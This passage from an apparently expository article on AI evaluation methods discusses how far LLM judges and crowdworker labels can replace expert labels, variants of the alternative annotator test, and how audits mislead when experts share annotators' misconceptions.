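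In tests on exam questions and chatbot replies, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor was usually below 2, often far below. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the only exceptions occurred when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes/no verdict helped a little. A better judge raises the limit, so one that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could reduce the number of labels needed to as little as a quarter. Larger savings are also possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

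The same limit applies to crowdworkers. If a model is more accurate than the majority vote of its annotators, more votes from those annotators can replace at most half of the expert labels needed to measure its accuracy. Using uncorrected annotator labels is worse, because they can rank classifiers in reverse order of accuracy. This happens when yes/no classifiers are right wherever the annotators are right and also on some items the annotators get wrong, since each extra right answer counts as an error.

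### The alternative annotator test against a trusted expert

The standard alternative annotator test from Calderon and colleagues passes models that have learned the annotators' shared errors. An appendix to their paper describes a version better suited to detecting drift. One trusted expert labels the items, and the test compares how closely the model and each non-expert match the expert's labels. Reliable gold labels, if available, can replace the expert's. Researchers who want to claim that the model is more accurate should also remove the allowance for its lower cost.

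This version counts how many people the model beats, which a comparison with their average may not show. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model is above their average of 60 but has beaten only one of them. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could still make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators.

Splitting the test by topic can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the overall result. On images of skin lesions, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators overall, as well as on the number of colours and the presence of a bluish glow. But it beat only one of them on asymmetry and none on irregular borders.

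The test can also give misleading results when most of the labels are the same. When experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their articles, they gave the top score 89 percent of the time. A small Mistral model gave it 97 percent of the time and passed the test, even though its scores correlated only 0.10 with the experts', while GPT-4o failed with a correlation of 0.62. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. They propose similar weighting for subjective tasks, so that a minority's objections to a comment count for more.

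### When the experts share the annotators' error

All the methods that use trusted labels treat them as the target. If the experts share a misconception with the annotators, the methods will measure distance from the wrong target.

Suppose this misconception affects 60 of the audit's 2,000 comments (3 percent) and the model is right about them. All 60 are disputed, about 20 are in the experts' sample, and the experts wrongly decide those 20 in the annotator's favour. The correct count would be 75 to 15 instead of 55 to 35, so the model's true lead is 9 points, but the audit shows only 3. If the model has learned the misconception instead, the 60 comments are among the agreed ones and the experts approve their wrong labels. The measured gap is still correct, but both accuracies are 3 points too high.

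| Test | If the model repeats the misconception | If the model corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering of departures | Finds nothing, because the labels agree | Finds a cluster that could be mistaken for drift |
| Second look by annotators | Finds nothing | Annotators reject the correction |
| More annotators per item | The majority confirms the mistake | The majority outvotes the model |
| Expert audit | Counts the mistake as right | Counts the correction as wrong |
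| Prediction-powered inference | Estimates the model's accuracy too high | Estimates it too low |
| Alternative annotator test | Favours the model | Penalises the model |
| Unrelated judge | Works only if the judge lacks the misconception | Works only if the judge lacks the misconception |
| Later outcome or mechanical check | Detects the mistake | Confirms the correction |

More expert labels don't help, since they only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. Researchers can sometimes correct for the experts' mistakes statistically. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover a judge's true error rates from imperfect human labels. But the researcher must already know how often the humans are wrong, and for any given true answer, the judge's errors must be independent of theirs, which they aren't if the judge and the humans share a misconception.

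Only evidence that doesn't depend on the experts' beliefs can expose the error. Stockfish could settle the disputed chess moves, and Goldberg could use patients' diagnoses to show that the psychologists misjudged the questionnaire scores. Even a few cases with such evidence are valuable, because researchers can test the experts on them before relying on their judgment elsewhere.

Value judgements rarely have an outside check of this kind. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which calculates how many human reviews a study needs, treats expert ratings as the standard in areas such as safety and mental health, so the precision it offers is about what experts think. If a study aims to measure the views of an affected group, members of that group should be the reviewers, because an audit by outside specialists could give a precise estimate of the specialists' views instead.
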